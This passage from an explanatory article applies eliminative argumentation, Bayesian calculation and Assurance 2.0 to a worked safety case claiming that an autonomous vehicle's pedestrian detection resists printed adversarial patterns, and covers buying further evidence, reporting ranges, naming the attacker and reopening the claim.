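| 1 | Penetration test | But the test vehicle ran an older software release | Removed: the build records match |
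| 2 | Penetration test | Unless patterns work better on people who are walking | Removed: the testers repeated the test with people crossing the road |
| 3 | Penetration test | Unless a pattern unlike the published ones works | Remains |
| 4 | Test suite | But the detector's training data included the same images | Removed: a comparison of the files found no duplicates |
| 5 | Test suite | Unless the detector finds the pedestrian too late | Removed: engineers rescored the suite using the stopping distance |
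| 6 | Test suite | Unless full-body clothing works where small patches fail | Remains |
| 7 | Redundancy analysis | But the engineers analysed an old version of the fusion software | Removed: the version numbers match |
| 8 | Redundancy analysis | Unless the fusion software discards objects that the camera does not report | Removed: the vehicle still braked in simulation when engineers deleted the camera's detections |
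| 9 | Redundancy analysis | Unless one object deceives the camera and the lidar together | Remains |
| 10 | Monitoring | Unless nobody attacked the fleet | Remains |

The score is 6|10. Real cases are much larger. Diemert and Weber counted an average of 99 defeaters per case in six published cases, and an average of 20 residual doubts per case in the five that listed them.

Doubts 3, 6 and 9 all arise because nobody has designed an attack against the finished vehicle and all its sensors. The score counts them as three separate problems, but one new evaluation could address them all.

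Doubt 10 is easier to deal with because the manufacturer can leave out the monitoring evidence. Leaving it out would lower the Bayesian results given below by at most about one percentage point.

Under Assurance 2.0, the four remaining doubts leave the claim unsupported unless the engineers can justify accepting them. Doubts 3, 6 and 9 would be hard to accept, since researchers have demonstrated the kinds of attack described in 6 and 9. A strict assessor would therefore stop here and report no percentage. The calculations below show the results if the assessor continues.

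### Two Bayesian results

If the four items miss flaws independently, a vehicle for which the claim is false passes them all with probability 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.048. Confidence in the claim is then 1 / 1.048, or 95.4 per cent.

Doubts 3, 6 and 9 are good reasons to reject that assumption. Suppose instead that, if the claim is false, there is a 0.2 chance that the flaw lies in a blind spot shared by all four items. The pass rates in the first table then apply only to other flaws, and the vehicle passes everything with probability:

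0.2 + 0.8 × 0.048 = 0.238

Confidence falls to 80.7 per cent, and doubt is about four times as large as before.

*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) proposes evaluating defeaters to produce an additional doubt, *d*, about the claim. The shared blind spot is one way to get *d*. In this example, *d* is the difference between the two results, 14.7 percentage points.

The assessor also has to say which flaws the pass rates cover. If the 0.4 for the penetration test already includes flaws in the blind spot, the rate for other flaws is (0.4 − 0.2) / 0.8 = 0.25. Adjusting all four rates this way gives 82.8 per cent instead of 80.7. The difference is small, but a reviewer can't reproduce the result without knowing which reading the assessor used.

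### Two Assurance 2.0 results

Bloomfield and Rushby use the posterior from each item of evidence as the confidence it provides, so the inputs to their formulas are the percentages in the last column of the first table. The maximum is 76.9 per cent. The product of doubts gives:

1 − 0.286 × 0.231 × 0.333 × 0.444 = 0.990

This is well above the Bayesian figure of 95.4 per cent, even though both calculations assume independence. As in the coin-toss example, each posterior already includes the assessor's initial confidence of 50 per cent, so the formula counts it four times.

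The inputs should instead be the shares of possible flaws that each item would have revealed, which are one minus the pass rates:

- 60 per cent for the penetration test
- 70 per cent for the test suite
- 50 per cent for the redundancy analysis
- 20 per cent for monitoring

The product of doubts is now 0.048, so the four items together remove 95.2 per cent of the initial doubt. The initial doubt was 0.5, so 0.024 remains. Confidence in the claim is the probability initially assigned to its being true, also 0.5, divided by the sum of that probability and the remaining doubt. This gives 0.5 / 0.524, or 95.4 per cent, the same as the Bayesian result.

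The maximum doesn't have this problem because it uses only one item. If the pass rates are correct, it is also the lowest possible result, since a vulnerable vehicle can't pass all four items more often than it passes the test suite alone. But the maximum still depends on the suite's pass rate, which may be too low. If the pass rates omit a shared blind spot of 0.2, a vulnerable vehicle passes the suite with probability 0.44 instead of 0.3, and the maximum falls to 69.4 per cent.

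Assurance 2.0 would also multiply the result by the confidence in a sideclaim, such as "the vehicle has no flaw that all four items would miss". Before the tests, the probability of such a flaw is 0.5 × 0.2, so confidence in the sideclaim is 90 per cent. Multiplying this by 99.0 per cent gives 89.1 per cent, which is still too high.

Part of the remaining error comes from using the pre-test confidence in the sideclaim. Clean results rule out most vehicles with ordinary flaws but none with a flaw in the blind spot, so confidence in the sideclaim drops from 90 to 83.9 per cent. If the sideclaim is true, confidence in the main claim is 96.3 per cent. Multiplying these two figures gives 80.7 per cent, which matches the Bayesian calculation.

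| Method | Result | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Eliminative argumentation | 6 out of 10 | The list includes the doubts that matter |
| Assurance 2.0, logical stage | Unsupported | None of the four remaining doubts is acceptable |
| Maximum of the posteriors | 76.9% | The best item covers everything the others cover |
| Bayes with a shared blind spot of 0.2 | 80.7% | All four items miss one-fifth of possible flaws |
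| Bayes with independence | 95.4% | The items miss flaws independently |
| Product of doubts, using shares of flaws revealed | 95.4% after including the prior | The items miss flaws independently |
| Product of doubts, using posteriors | 99.0% | None that justifies the result, because it counts the prior four times |

### What to buy next

Suppose the manufacturer can afford one more item of evidence. One option is another test suite of the same kind. A vulnerable vehicle always passes it if the flaw is in the blind spot, and passes 30 per cent of the time otherwise. The other option is an adaptive evaluation, in which a team studies the finished vehicle and designs attacks against all its defences together. A vulnerable vehicle passes it 50 per cent of the time if the flaw is in the blind spot, and 20 per cent of the time otherwise.

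If the vehicle passes the new item as well, the probability that a vulnerable vehicle would have passed everything is:

- 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.048 × 0.3 = 0.212 with the second suite
- 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.048 × 0.2 = 0.108 with the adaptive evaluation

| Purchase | Confidence after a pass | Chance that it reveals a flaw |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80.7% | – |
| Second test suite | 82.5% | 2.2% |
| Adaptive evaluation | 90.3% | 10.6% |

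No number of extra suites could raise confidence above 83.3 per cent. The adaptive evaluation is also nearly five times as likely to reveal a flaw. Finding a flaw may be worth more to the manufacturer than a pass, because engineers can fix it before the vehicle goes on sale. If a flaw is equally valuable to find whichever test finds it, the adaptive evaluation is better value unless it costs about five times as much.

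The adaptive team is also better at finding ordinary flaws, but its advantage in this comparison does not depend on that. A team that found no ordinary flaws would raise confidence as much as the second suite if it found about 13 per cent of the flaws in the blind spot. The assumption that the team finds half of those flaws is harder to defend because nobody can test it directly. If the team found only one in five, a pass would still raise confidence to 85.6 per cent, more than any number of suites could achieve.

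A second adaptive evaluation of the same quality would raise confidence to 95.1 per cent if the two teams miss flaws independently, but two teams from the same laboratory would probably tend to miss the same flaws.

The list of doubts leads to the same choice without using probabilities. Another suite with small patches would remove none of the four remaining doubts. A clean adaptive evaluation would address doubts 3, 6 and 9, although engineers would have to add new doubts about the team's skill and the time it had.

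Published guidance supports looking for this kind of evidence. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Assurance Case Guidance* (2021), from a British professional network for safety-critical systems, recommends that assurance activities be broad enough to avoid bias and to seek counter-evidence. It also lists deciding whether to collect more evidence as one use of an assurance case.

In the pedestrian-detection benchmark by Zheng and colleagues, the three best defences had almost the same average score, but their lowest scores were 41, 47 and 56 per cent. The manufacturer should therefore ask in the contract for the worst result as well as the average. It should also ask whether the system found the pedestrian, because the defence that located patches best was not the one that protected pedestrian detection best.

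In the benchmark's physical tests, the defences did worst when the camera viewed the patch within about 30 degrees of head-on. The photographs were taken from 3, 6 and 9 metres away. A car at 40 km/h covers 11 metres in a second, so an evaluation of this claim has to include greater distances.

### Reporting the result

If a confidence figure assumes independence, the manufacturer should state that assumption next to the figure and give evidence for it. According to the SCSC Assurance Case Working Group, an assertion without evidence is acceptable only if practitioners in the field would find its truth self-evident. Independence between two tests of the same vehicle is rarely self-evident. Suitable evidence would be a record of what the tests have in common, including the people who designed the attacks.

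Testing in several settings is not enough to show that the results are independent. The new United Nations technical regulation on automated driving requires virtual, track and real-world testing, according to GlobalAutoRegs. A manufacturer could satisfy that requirement for perception attacks by using the same twenty printed patterns in all three settings, and all three would then miss a weakness that only a different pattern exposes.

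The manufacturer should also report a range. If the shared blind spot could plausibly be from 0.1 to 0.3, confidence in the example is between 75 and 87 per cent. If reasonable assessors might also start with confidence from 30 to 70 per cent, the range widens to 56 to 94 per cent.

Such a wide range supports the concerns about numbers that practitioners raised with Diemert, Shortt and Weber, at least when the range includes the level of confidence the manufacturer needs. In that case, a decision-maker learns more from the four remaining doubts than from "80.7 per cent".

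The numbers are more dependable for choosing between tests. With the pass rates above, the adaptive evaluation raises confidence more than the second suite does, for any prior and any size of blind spot. A manufacturer could therefore use the calculation to plan its testing and still report the result in words. *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* also suggests using calculated confidence to explore the effect of new evidence. It leaves automated "what-if" analysis to future work, but a spreadsheet is enough for an example this small.

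### Naming the attacker

The claim should specify which attackers it covers, because even thorough evidence can have nothing to do with attacks. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents a complete safety case for the machine-learning part of a system that brakes automatically for pedestrians in a simulator. The paper follows a process that produces 34 items of safety evidence, covering requirements, data, training, testing and deployment.

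Borg and colleagues also followed the draft of ISO 21448, a standard on hazards that arise even when a vehicle has no fault. The standard covers foreseeable misuse but excludes deliberate attacks, and they say that they do not discuss security. If a manufacturer used the same kind of evidence to support the claim about printed patterns, the shared blind spot could be close to 1, and 34 good results would leave confidence near 50 per cent.

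The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group recommends that an assurance case have a clearly bounded scope and state the limits of its validity. A buyer who reads only "80.7 per cent confidence that the vehicle resists attack" would not know that the claim excludes lasers and night driving, so wherever the manufacturer quotes the figure, it must also state the attacker and conditions the claim covers.

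### Reopening the claim

The claim also needs an end date and a list of events that would reopen it sooner. Digital NSW's *Test and verify security*, guidance from the New South Wales government, calls for penetration tests before and after a digital service goes live and after any significant change. It explains that secure technology can become insecure when somebody publishes a new vulnerability. The advice is for digital services, but the reasoning also applies to a vehicle whose detector changes with a software update.

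For the pedestrian claim, the list might include these events:

- A software update changes the detector, the sensor fusion or the braking.
- Researchers publish a printed attack that works on a similar combination of sensors.
- The fleet records a late or missed pedestrian that engineers can't explain.
- Somebody discovers that two items of evidence used the same source of attacks.

The manufacturer can calculate in advance how much each event would change confidence. If an update replaces the detector, the results from the penetration test, test suite and monitoring no longer apply. Only the redundancy analysis still counts, so confidence falls from 80.7 to 62.5 per cent until the manufacturer repeats the tests. If two teams turn out to have used the same patterns and the assessor raises the value for the shared blind spot from 0.2 to 0.4, confidence falls from 80.7 to 70 per cent.

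Gohar and colleagues include such triggers among their criteria for documenting a defeater, along with arrangements for monitoring it. They also point out that systems that update a case automatically need triggers specified in advance and don't handle changes in context. For example, a new fashion for clothes with large printed faces might confuse the detector without matching any of the specified triggers.

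*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* calls uncertainty about such outside changes "contextual doubt" and suggests monitoring the safety case in operation as one way to manage it. A fixed end date also helps because it forces a review even if nobody has noticed a change. At the review, engineers should look for new doubts before recalculating, since repeating the old calculation after twelve uneventful months would give almost the same answer.
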